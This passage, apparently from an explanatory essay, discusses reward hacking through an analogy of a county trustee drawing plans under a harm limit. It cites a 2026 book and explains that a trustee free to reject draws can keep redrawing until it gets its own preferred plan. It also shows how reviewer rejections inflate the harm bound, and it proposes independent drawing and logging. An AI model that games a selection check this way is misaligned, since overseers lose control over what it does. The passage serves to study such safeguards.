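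*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that none of these limits repairs a bad score. The county would still need its fen rule and independent surveys, and it would have to make sure they didn't undo the limit. If the trustee may reject a draw and try again, it can keep drawing until it gets the plan it would have chosen itself. Reviewers can also weaken the limit unintentionally. If they approve only one draw in ten, the limit on harm they can't recognize rises from 10 to 100 times the ordinary level. Someone other than the trustee should therefore make the draw and record every rejection. If reviewers reject most of the plans, the county should look for better ones to draw from.
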